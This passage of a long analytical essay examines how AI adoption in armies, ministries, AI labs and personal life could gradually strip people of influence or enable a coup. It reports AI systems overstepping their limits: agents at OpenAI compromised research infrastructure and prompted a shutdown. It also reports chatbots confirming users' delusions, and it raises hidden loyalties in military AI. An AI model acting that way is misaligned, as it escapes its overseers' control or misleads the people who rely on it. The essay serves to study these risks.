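A coup is sudden and coordinated, so it isn't gradual disempowerment, but years of ordinary AI adoption could make one easier. Each purchase of an AI system for logistics, surveillance or air defense might be sensible by itself but would slightly reduce the number of people whose refusal could stop an illegal order. The danger would then depend more on who could give the systems instructions than on how many of them the army had.

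Davidson and colleagues want military AI to refuse illegal orders, outside experts to check systems for hidden loyalties, and several independent groups to have access to the strongest models. These measures would protect against a coup even if adoption were fast. They would do much less about the intelligence curse, in which a government stays within the law but loses interest in its citizens.

### Rule by a few and loss of influence by everyone

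D measures how much AI decides, but not whom the AI serves. Suppose a president commands an army of obedient drones. AI makes nearly all the battlefield decisions, so D is high, but the president has gained power. Now suppose a cabinet approves whatever laws its AI system recommends because no minister can judge the alternatives. D may be just as high, but even the ministers have lost influence.

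It is fairly clear how adoption by a few institutions could lead to the first outcome. The second requires an additional step, because the people at the top own companies and hold offices, which gives them both the means and the motive to protect themselves. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, leaders can ask for an honest warning when they are about to lose control. There may also be few enough important governments and AI companies for their leaders to negotiate with one another. It is hard to see why they would all compete so fiercely that each ended up powerless.

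In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud answers with two historical examples. English aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see the Industrial Revolution happening, but most of the new wealth went to others. Kings who once held absolute power were eventually succeeded by figureheads. Owning something on paper may therefore give people little protection if they neither produce anything nor understand how the economy works. Duvenaud admits that this is one of the less certain parts of the argument and that people might keep a small share of the wealth indefinitely.

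One weakness of the comparison is that aristocrats and kings lost power to manufacturers, workers and parliaments, which had their own interests and were willing to fight for them. AI systems that do what their owners ask have no such interests. For owners to lose power in the same way, the systems would have to pursue other goals, at least slightly, or competition would have to be so strong that every leader who paused to check what the AI was doing fell behind. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to be that strong. This seems more plausible for military decisions that must be made within seconds than for decisions about taxes or schools, where a month's delay rarely causes a country to lose its independence.

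Whether a few people rule or everyone loses influence matters a good deal for prevention, though most people might not care much, since they would have little influence in either case. To prevent rule by a few, a country has to divide control of its AI among people who can block one another. Those people must also understand the AI's decisions well enough to overrule them if the country is to keep everyone from losing influence.

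### Why ordinary workers may keep their leverage

Powerful institutions that adopt AI still depend on human work if the rest of the economy does. An automated army needs chips, electricity, fuel and spare parts. If people still mine the copper, drive the trucks and repair the power lines, they can refuse to work, and the army's software doesn't do their jobs. On this view, the slow reorganization of ordinary workplaces protects people even if the armed forces adopt AI quickly.

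The same is true of revenue. When citizens withhold taxes, the government immediately loses roughly the share of its revenue that comes from them multiplied by the fraction they withhold. If a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from people's work and spending, and people withhold a quarter of that, it loses 20 percent of its revenue. A government that gets only 25 percent from them loses about 6 percent. Automating the police doesn't change the share of revenue that comes from citizens, though it might make organizing a tax strike much more dangerous.

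Kulveit and colleagues note that governments also need most people to comply without being forced, even to collect taxes and keep order. AI surveillance could make coercion easier, but frightened people may work badly, hide their income or emigrate, which would harm a country that still needs skilled workers.

Armies depend on their suppliers as well. The Pentagon increasingly relies on technology companies for its AI, with Palantir and Anduril leading the growth in contracts, according to the Brennan Center. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk," and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology (Firstpost). Yet less than 24 hours after the designation, the US military reportedly used Anthropic's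 model Claude as it began operations in Iran (Sullivan, 2026, *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*).

The dispute supports both sides. The supplier could object publicly, and the army evidently could not replace it immediately. But the government could punish the company, and had also bought AI from several others, including through contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Having four suppliers makes an army less vulnerable to moral objections from any one of them. The leverage in this case also belonged to the company's managers. Ordinary citizens had none unless they worked there or could influence the company in some other way.

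A government can also come to depend on only a few groups of workers. It might need the engineers at its power stations and chip factories long after it could do without most other workers. It could pay those engineers very well and ignore everyone else, much as oil states buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Workers as a whole therefore keep their leverage only while essential work is spread across many people, or while the workers with the most leverage use it on behalf of the rest. The Iranian oil workers used theirs that way, but a small and privileged workforce may not.

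### Which kinds of influence each route removes

Economy-wide adoption and adoption by a few institutions remove different kinds of influence, and they do so in a different order.

| Source of people's influence | AI spreads through the economy | Armies and ministries delegate to AI | A small group stages an AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, strikes and spending | Shrinks as employers need fewer people | Mostly remains | Remains if the economy needs workers, though new rulers may ban strikes |
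| Taxes | Shrinks as revenue shifts to AI companies | Mostly remains | Remains until revenue shifts |
| Refusal by soldiers and officials | Remains while the state employs people | Shrinks directly | Already mostly gone, or the coup fails |
| Elections and courts | Remain in law, with less economic power behind them | Remain in law, but with fewer people to enforce them | Disappear or become a formality |
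| Leaders' own control | Remains at first, especially for owners of capital | Remains if leaders can understand and overrule the AI | Grows for the group that takes power |

Each route on its own leaves people some bargaining power. Workers who have lost their economic value might still vote for a larger share of the wealth, and soldiers might refuse to suppress them. Citizens facing an automated army might still bring the economy to a halt. The combination is the most dangerous case, because each kind of influence partly backs up the others. If the state automated its security forces first, people could lose the ability to resist before they lost their jobs, and the later spread of AI through the economy would meet much less opposition.

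Adoption by a few institutions could do lasting damage even if it didn't complete gradual disempowerment. Slow adoption elsewhere gives people time to respond, but they can use that time only while the state still has reason to listen to them.

### What the exclusion of military AI leaves open

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis." That is a reasonable limit for one essay, but their argument for slow diffusion, which is based on adoption in hospitals, factories, offices and cars, therefore doesn't cover the institutions that matter most if disempowerment happens through adoption by a powerful few.

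Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy writing in a personal capacity, argues that the usual checks on AI adoption are weaker in the armed forces. A profitable company can wait for others to test a new technology, but a commander fears that the enemy will get it first. Under the Pentagon's AI strategy, the department is to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment." Failures largely harm taxpayers and civilians in war zones. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. A judge can notice when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but outsiders may never learn whether a military system chose the wrong target. Courts also often defer to the government on national security.

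The military bears a smaller share of the loss from a mistake and learns about the mistake later. Both facts make human review less attractive under the earlier calculation of when a check is worthwhile. Orders from above also discourage it, as with the January 2026 memorandum, reported by The Nation (2026), that directed the Pentagon to become "AI-first."

Other barriers do carry over to armies, which have old equipment, tacit knowledge and departments that have to change together. The United States used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Commanders also want reliable weapons, and a system that fires on its own side gives them a strong reason to keep people in charge. Military adoption also isn't a reliable guide to the rest of the state. Sullivan observes that no government seems eager to let similar AI distribute civil benefits, so welfare offices may remain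 slow to adopt it even if military targeting units adopt it quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor do worry about concentrated power in civilian life, and they recommend resilience, which often means making powerful AI more widely available. In the weighted model, this would reduce the pivotal institutions' share of influence but raise adoption everywhere else. Suppose that share fell from 50 to 30 percent while adoption in all other institutions doubled to 0.6. D would fall from 0.144 to about 0.106, so the policy would be worthwhile. It would work best against a dominant company, because its customers and rivals could build on other models. It would help far less against an army, because citizens with their own powerful AI still wouldn't have weapons.

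## How far armies, governments and AI companies have adopted AI

Sullivan argues that armed forces face weaker checks on adopting AI than companies do. If so, they should be ahead of companies in adopting it by now. There is more evidence about the American military than about any other, because of its war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026.

### Targeting with Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage that its analysts had no time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir replaced it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the resulting software, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition models draw a box around a possible target, and an analyst can confirm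 or correct the label. The software then ranks the available aircraft and missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Language models, so far Anthropic's Claude, help analysts search documents and look for patterns in thousands of detections.

The AI system Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. By the White House's count, the United States had struck more than 13,000 targets within 38 days (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

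AI's effect on staffing may matter more for gradual disempowerment than its effect on speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of the Iraq war's best targeting team, which had more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, but if the ratio is even roughly right, the military now needs far fewer people to cooperate to choose and strike targets.

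Officers still approve the strikes, and military lawyers examine the target lists. Witnesses told Congress in September that such approval may not amount to control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The strike rate alone isn't enough to tell whether they are right. If 20 reviewers were on duty at all times and each target needed only one, they could spend about 29 minutes on each of 1,000 targets a day. Many targets had also been on file for years, so reviewers could have examined them long before the war.

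AI played a much smaller part in deciding what the war was for. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the war, reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, though Iran was still fighting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Maven had removed one bottleneck, but the remaining ones were political and strategic.

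### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while other counts exceed 170. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. As of November 26 the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, so every account of the cause depends on unnamed officials or preliminary results.

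In the most detailed account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) blames people and writes that the base was probably a "deliberate" target, one that analysts select in advance, on a list the US has compiled over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings mentioned the school, but the analysts either missed this or failed to enter it in the database. Reviewers recheck the targets in the last day or two before a strike, and if something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Nobody has established whether anyone asked for this comparison at Minab.

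Other reports give AI a larger role. Klare describes a preliminary military assessment in which the school was wrongly mapped as part of the base and ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He also cites officials who told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Media reports summarized by O'Connor mention outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, which could all be true. But the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that people draw up target lists "independent of AI," which is hard to reconcile with an AI-generated list. He said AI helps decide when to strike a target that a person has selected (DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026)).

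On any of these accounts, human review failed. A reviewer who consults the same outdated map as the analyst can't catch the analyst's mistake. More AI might have helped, since software compares images well. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that the problem isn't whether AI was part of the targeting process. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards.

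The Pentagon had been cutting the staff who did such checking. In 2025 it ended a program, begun in 2022, that required planners to map where civilians were and analyze the risks before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration also lowered the rank at which officers could authorize lethal force. Central Command, which runs the war, cut its civilian harm staff from ten people to one (Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*). No improvement in AI required these political choices, which in effect raised delegation (d) by weakening the check.

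Supporters of military AI often say it will make strikes more precise. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, looked at early uses of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Reported harm rose after Maven's introduction, though a change in the number or location of US strikes could also explain the rise.

### Nine years, then a rush

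Maven took almost nine years from its founding to the opening day in Iran, which is not obviously faster than a large company adopts new technology. Most of its growth came late. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and if Palantir is right that the number doubles every six months, it would have had about 80,000 a year later. The ceiling on Palantir's contract rose from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion between May 2024 and May 2025 (DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026)).

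In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, an acquisition program with its own permanent line in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of September. The change brings steady money, training and formal testing, but Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University, worries that it will also stifle what made the system popular. She thinks Maven grew so fast because it had "very little structure," and doubts that it would have done so as a program of record (DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026)).

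The military faced some of the same obstacles as any office. Soldiers lacked formal training, and the services had not bought enough computing power. Secrecy also slowed adoption, because software takes a long time to integrate into a classified network. As a result, Anthropic was the Pentagon's only supplier of language models on classified networks when the two fell out, and Michael said he couldn't easily replace it. In late August a judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

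### Chatbots for three million staff

The Pentagon is also an enormous bureaucracy, and its office staff have taken up AI very quickly. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a site that at first offered a version of Google's Gemini for unclassified work. Michael says the department had 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million by June, and that the 1.5 million used AI every day. The claim of daily use seems optimistic, since the count may include people who logged in once because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told everyone to. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by the end of August the site had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million, or 57 percent.

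Michael attributes the jump to removing barriers at work, where employees who already used chatbots at home had no approved tool and the rules were unclear. Use rose about nineteenfold in the six months after management supplied a product much like the ones consumers already had. This is some of the best evidence that uptake can be the binding constraint, since use by American workers as a whole barely changed over the same period. The increase also partly reflects how far behind the department had been. Its 57 percent usage rate is above the roughly 40 percent of American workers who use generative AI for their jobs, but the department's measure is looser.

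Staff mostly use AI for routine work on personnel files, contracts, logistics and job descriptions. Michael's most impressive example is a report to Congress that would have taken 200 hours of staff time but took five with AI. Staff have also built more than 100,000 AI agents for particular tasks. Employees can reject the drafts they ask for, so adoption (a) has risen much more than delegation.

### Civilian ministries

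Civilian ministries started later or moved more cautiously, but their official figures are older, so a direct comparison with the Pentagon in 2026 would be unfair.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in July 2025 that AI uses at 11 federal agencies had nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that uses of generative AI had risen from 32 to 282. Many were for internal work such as drafting and finding information. Agencies complained of tight budgets, a lack of technical resources and difficulty complying with existing federal policy.

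Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies for a 2024 report and found that 37 percent had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes. Later that year, 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. An evaluation of Copilot in the business department found no good evidence that the time saved made the department more productive. In Australia, more than 7,000 public servants had access to Copilot in a 2024 trial, but only about a third used it daily.

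Counting AI uses gives a tool that summarizes meetings the same weight as one that helps decide who gets a benefit. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used machine learning to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main welfare benefit. The department says an official always makes the final decision, but the software still affects people by determining whose request gets a closer look.

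Australia once went much further with software that wasn't AI. Under a scheme known as Robodebt, the welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. If the result didn't match what the person had reported every two weeks, and the person couldn't prove otherwise, the system raised a debt. Someone who had earned A$26,000 in six months and then lived on benefits for six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks all year. Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year by hand, while the automated system sent out about 20,000 notices a week. The scheme unlawfully claimed around A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people before the government abandoned the method in November 2019, when it could no longer defend the practice in court.

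Robodebt shows that ministries can be quick to delegate. The government wanted to recover money, and the mistakes mostly harmed poor people who had trouble fighting back. But courts could eventually overrule it, and a public inquiry later exposed how officials had ignored legal warnings, whereas victims of a mistaken air strike have no comparable way to stop the next one.

### Agents at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

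AI companies have gone furthest in using AI for their core work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents ran for less time than the staff worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the August figure as three days of research output for each human day. But OpenAI measured the agents' running time, which can include time spent producing nothing useful.

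A second *Research acceleration* report from OpenAI (2026), from November, estimates that in October agents working without help completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate depended heavily on the kind of task. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching for faults in training runs that engineers had already set up, but only 25 percent of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If three of every four attempts fail, someone who understands inference has to check which one worked.

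Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's figure, which covers single tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to give to agents. A code change may involve several such tasks. If one needed three in a row, each with an independent 46 percent chance of success, an agent would complete the change unaided about 10 percent of the time. That is close to the 12 percent of changes at Google DeepMind that needed no such help, though the match is partly luck.

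Neither figure measures delegation exactly, because a researcher may still read every line of a result that an agent produced unaided. At OpenAI, people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

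Managers can also stop the agents. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of the system it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it further restricted a model called Astra because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59 percent within a week, but researchers offset about 85 percent of that drop by using other models, so the restriction did little to slow the research as a whole.

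### Faster than ordinary firms?

The figures below measure very different things, so they can show where AI is in heavy use but can't rank the institutions precisely.

| Institution | Extent of use in 2026 | Main tasks | Who can overrule the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US forces in Iran | More than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours with Maven's help | Finding targets and matching them to weapons | Officers and military lawyers |
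| Pentagon offices | 1.7 million users, about 57% of staff | Drafting, summarizing, paperwork | The employee using it |
| OpenAI's research staff | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Writing code, running and monitoring experiments | Researchers and managers |
| American workforce | 40.5% of workers, 5.3% of work hours | Mostly help with single tasks | The worker or employer |

OpenAI is far ahead of ordinary firms in using AI, in large part because it can afford to use more. In the November report, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, four times as much as in mid-August. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000, more than almost any employer could justify for one worker. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day. OpenAI's real cost is lower because it runs its own models. It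 also employs people who know exactly what the models can do, and code is easier to test than most office work.

Weak outside regulation also makes it easier for AI companies to adopt AI. A drug company has to convince a regulator before it sells a product, but OpenAI needs no outside approval to let agents write its code. OpenAI says the law should require AI companies to track publicly how close they are to recursive self-improvement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. The company's own managers imposed the summer's restrictions and could have chosen not to.

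Urgency and money matter more for the American military. Besides Maven's contracts, the Pentagon wants close to $30 billion for computing in its next budget. But urgency can't be the whole explanation, because rivalry with China was already a concern in 2017 and Maven still took years to spread. The orders from Hegseth and Feinberg, and the decision to set aside unclear rules, came just before or during the fastest growth. Civilian ministries don't have as much money or a commander who can order three million people to use AI, and citizens can challenge their decisions in court.

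Secrecy slowed the Pentagon's adoption of language models on classified networks, but it also protects systems already in use from outside scrutiny. When DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon about Maven, a spokesperson declined to comment, citing operational security. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how far the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran.

How often people overrule the AI matters most, but has the least evidence. The Pentagon has not published how many targets officers rejected or how long they spent on each target. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents succeeded at the tasks in its September report. The best military evidence comes from one country and one war, and the figures on AI research come from two companies that each chose what to measure.

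## Personal use of AI, which no institution has to approve

A person needs only a phone to ask AI for advice about a job offer, a marriage or an election, whereas armies and ministries have to buy AI, connect it to their records and change their rules before they can rely on it. In the model D = q × a × d, the person sets both adoption (a) and delegation (d) by asking a question and acting on the answer, sometimes within a minute.

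About half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to survey figures cited in States United's *AI and Elections*. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) lists search and work as the most common uses, while one adult in ten turns to chatbots for emotional support. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily use in private life rose from 14 to 21 percent between April and November 2025. People's choices together decide elections and determine which ideas survive, even though one person's choices rarely matter to a society.

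### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and stories as competing variants that spread by being copied. Some, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Until now, both kinds have spread only through people, which limited the harm they could do. But AI can write a story, choose who sees it and pass it on to another AI system. Competition could then favor ideas that AI systems easily process and repeat, regardless of their effect on people.

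Their early example is Sydney, a volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. This is weak evidence that culture can continue without people, because people did most of the spreading and AI companies now usually modify their products to keep Sydney out. But it shows that a pattern can persist in AI models without anyone wanting it there.

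Kulveit and colleagues expect people to welcome AI into their culture because it offers patience, affection and tutoring, which are scarce among humans. Avoiding AI would become harder as more conversation and entertainment passed through it. People also need time to learn the dangers of a new medium, as they did with spam and social media. AI could produce and test new forms of persuasion faster than people learn.

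The old safeguard was never strong, since a harmful ideology could kill millions before the society that held it failed. People have also guided culture deliberately, through schools, criticism and rules about what may be published. Those methods depend on people's own judgment, so it matters a good deal how regular conversation with AI affects it.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. Their two coauthors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

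They call someone situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that are not authentically their own, or acts in ways that conflict with their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is worthless scrub, pressure them into putting economic needs first even though they care about nature, or draft a public comment that misstates their views.

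A transcript seldom shows someone's deeper values, so the study mostly measures *potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. A small model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard for a scale with only four levels.

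| What AI may distort | A severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

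The last column counts conversations with moderate as well as severe potential. These made up about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1 percent of those on software. Some users asked Claude for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them, and later returned to express regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me." Claude confirmed other users' belief that intelligence agencies were persecuting them.

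In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average where users had evidently adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted against their values, probably because many of them regretted it. A company that trained its AI only to please users could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 360 artificial prompts by choosing the answers that scored highest on Anthropic's standard preference model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. This did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

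Among conversations that users rated, the potential for disempowerment became more common during 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell why. Users may have grown more willing to confide in AI. Better models may also have given users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, which would raise the share of other kinds of conversation among those rated.

The percentages are shares of conversations, so they don't show how many people are affected. If someone has 300 conversations a year and each carries an independent 0.076 percent risk, the chance of at least one severe case is about 20 percent. The real figure is probably much lower, because severe cases are likely to cluster among a few vulnerable users, but the study didn't follow users across conversations. It also covers only one company's assistant, and a Claude model graded the conversations. Most importantly, the study has no comparison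 group, and someone who asked a flattering friend for advice might have been misled just as badly.

### How bad advice could become a wider loss

A chatbot can ruin someone's relationship without reducing humanity's influence, and people could lose their place in the economy even if every chatbot gave them excellent advice. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment, but they suggest a link between the two. People will compete with other people who use AI before they have to compete with AI working alone.

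Suppose a town has two newspapers. One writes its own editorials, while the other edits AI drafts, publishes three times as many and takes most of the readers. If the drafts consistently favor views that the second paper's editors wouldn't have reached themselves, the town's debate shifts even though a person approved every editorial. The same could happen wherever people working with AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that doesn't reflect their own values.

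An experiment supports the claim about values. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues found that people who wrote with a model that favored one side of an issue expressed more of the model's opinions. The experiment didn't test whether such human-AI teams also win readers or customers while keeping their distorted values.

### Using AI at work without permission

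Many people also use their own AI tools at work. In a 2024 survey by LinkedIn and Microsoft, which sells AI to employers, 78 percent of people who used AI at work brought their own tools. Doing so doesn't always break a rule, but in a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, nearly half of employees who used AI admitted to using it in ways that violated company policy, and two thirds had relied on its output without evaluating it.

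Surveys that ask managers about AI will miss some of this unapproved use. It can also be worse for oversight than rubber-stamping an official AI system's output, because an employer can't audit decisions it doesn't know AI has influenced. But a chatbot on an employee's phone usually can't pay invoices or change customer records, and a company can't reorganize around a tool it doesn't know about, so the employee is still necessary. Unapproved use may matter more as preparation for official adoption. The Pentagon's chatbot site grew so quickly partly because many staff already used chatbots at home.

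Personal use also brings AI into pivotal institutions. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he quite often asked AI tools for a second opinion. Sharma and colleagues cite a statistical analysis suggesting that British members of Parliament use AI to write speeches. No government department had to approve either practice. A prime minister who asks AI for a second opinion still makes the decision, but the habit could influence national policy long before any ministry formally adopts AI for that purpose.

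### Voters and the 2026 midterms

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll in which 21 percent of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10 percent to decide whom to vote for. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a much lower figure from an October Pew survey, in which 8 percent were using chatbots for election information. The 21 percent figure may be higher partly because it includes people who only planned to use AI.

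*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76 percent of that 8 percent looked up candidates' positions, 71 percent checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40 percent wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for. The last group is about 3 percent of all adults.

Even a small group can matter if the advice leans one way. If 10 percent of voters ask AI whom to support, and it moves a net 5 percent of them from one candidate to the other, then 0.5 percent of all voters switch. Each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the lead changes by one percentage point. With Pew's 3 percent instead of 10, it changes by 0.3 points. If different chatbots lean in opposite directions, the effects may cancel out. These numbers are only an illustration, since the polls don't measure whether AI changed anyone's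 vote.

Errors are a separate concern. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* finds that chatbots now avoid some obvious mistakes but still give voters less information than state and local sources do. *Voters are using AI to fact check* reports that when the British think tank Demos asked AI services about three constituencies in the Scottish election, 34 percent of the questions drew misinformation, including invented scandals and wrong election dates.

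### Is most of this use too shallow to matter?

A skeptic can point out that most people don't treat AI as an authority on public life. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner 2026) reports that 15 percent of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9 percent a year earlier. But 65 percent never did, and only 1 percent preferred to get news that way. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, 63 percent were uncomfortable with letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate. The skeptic can add that advice isn't control, since people have long consulted priests, newspapers and doctors and then done as they liked.

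The figures on use are a good reason to doubt that chatbots already direct public opinion, but they understate how much AI reaches people who never chose to consult it. Seventy-seven percent of American adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, according to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026).

People also often follow AI's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports a British randomized trial in which about three quarters of participants who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o later said they had done as it advised. They could have refused, and much of the advice may have been sensible, so this isn't control. Following good advice for reasons one understands does no harm, but it becomes a problem when people could no longer recognize bad advice or find a different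 opinion.

### What would turn advice into lost influence

Dependence is one condition for disempowerment, but Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowering. Their example is people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Losing the ability to weigh a political argument would be more serious, because voters need it to notice when an AI adviser is wrong. They may also not notice that they have lost it. Katherine Ognyanova, who worked on a July 2026 survey described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, said that using AI seems to "increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge." One survey can't establish cause. A useful test would be to take chatbots away from regular users for a month and see whether their decisions got worse.

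Advice would also have to be fairly uniform. When people rely on different advisers, they make different mistakes, and public debate can expose some of them. If millions of people rely on a few similar models, they can all make the same mistake at once, and agreement between neighbors is no longer evidence that either is right. Padmakumar and He (2024) found in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* that people's essays were more similar when they wrote with a model trained on human feedback, but not when they wrote with an earlier model without that training. Uniformity therefore depends partly on how companies train their models, which they could change.

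Finally, people would need to lack an independent source to check the chatbot against. Suppose a chatbot and a newspaper each independently get 10 of 100 questions wrong. Both will be wrong on only about one question, so a reader who compares them could catch nearly every mistake. If the newspaper copies its answers from the chatbot, both will be wrong on the same ten questions, and comparing them won't reveal any of the mistakes.

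Independent sources still exist, but people may be using them less. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) reports that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits with an AI summary and 15 percent of those without one. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of questions that produce summaries. Only 20 percent of Americans find it easy to verify AI-generated information, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). Publishers that lose visitors also lose income, and if a local paper closes, people can no longer use its reporting to check what a chatbot tells them.

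## The capability level at which slow failure would begin

Today's chatbots are already good enough to take readers away from a local newspaper. Running a country's courts, army and power stations without people would require far better AI. Anyone who asks how capable AI must become before people gradually lose influence therefore has to separate three levels:

- The *onset level* is the deployed capability at which influence starts to move away from people in a given institution.
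- The *lock-in level* is the deployed capability at which people could no longer realistically take that influence back.
- The *frontier* is what the best existing systems can do at a given moment.

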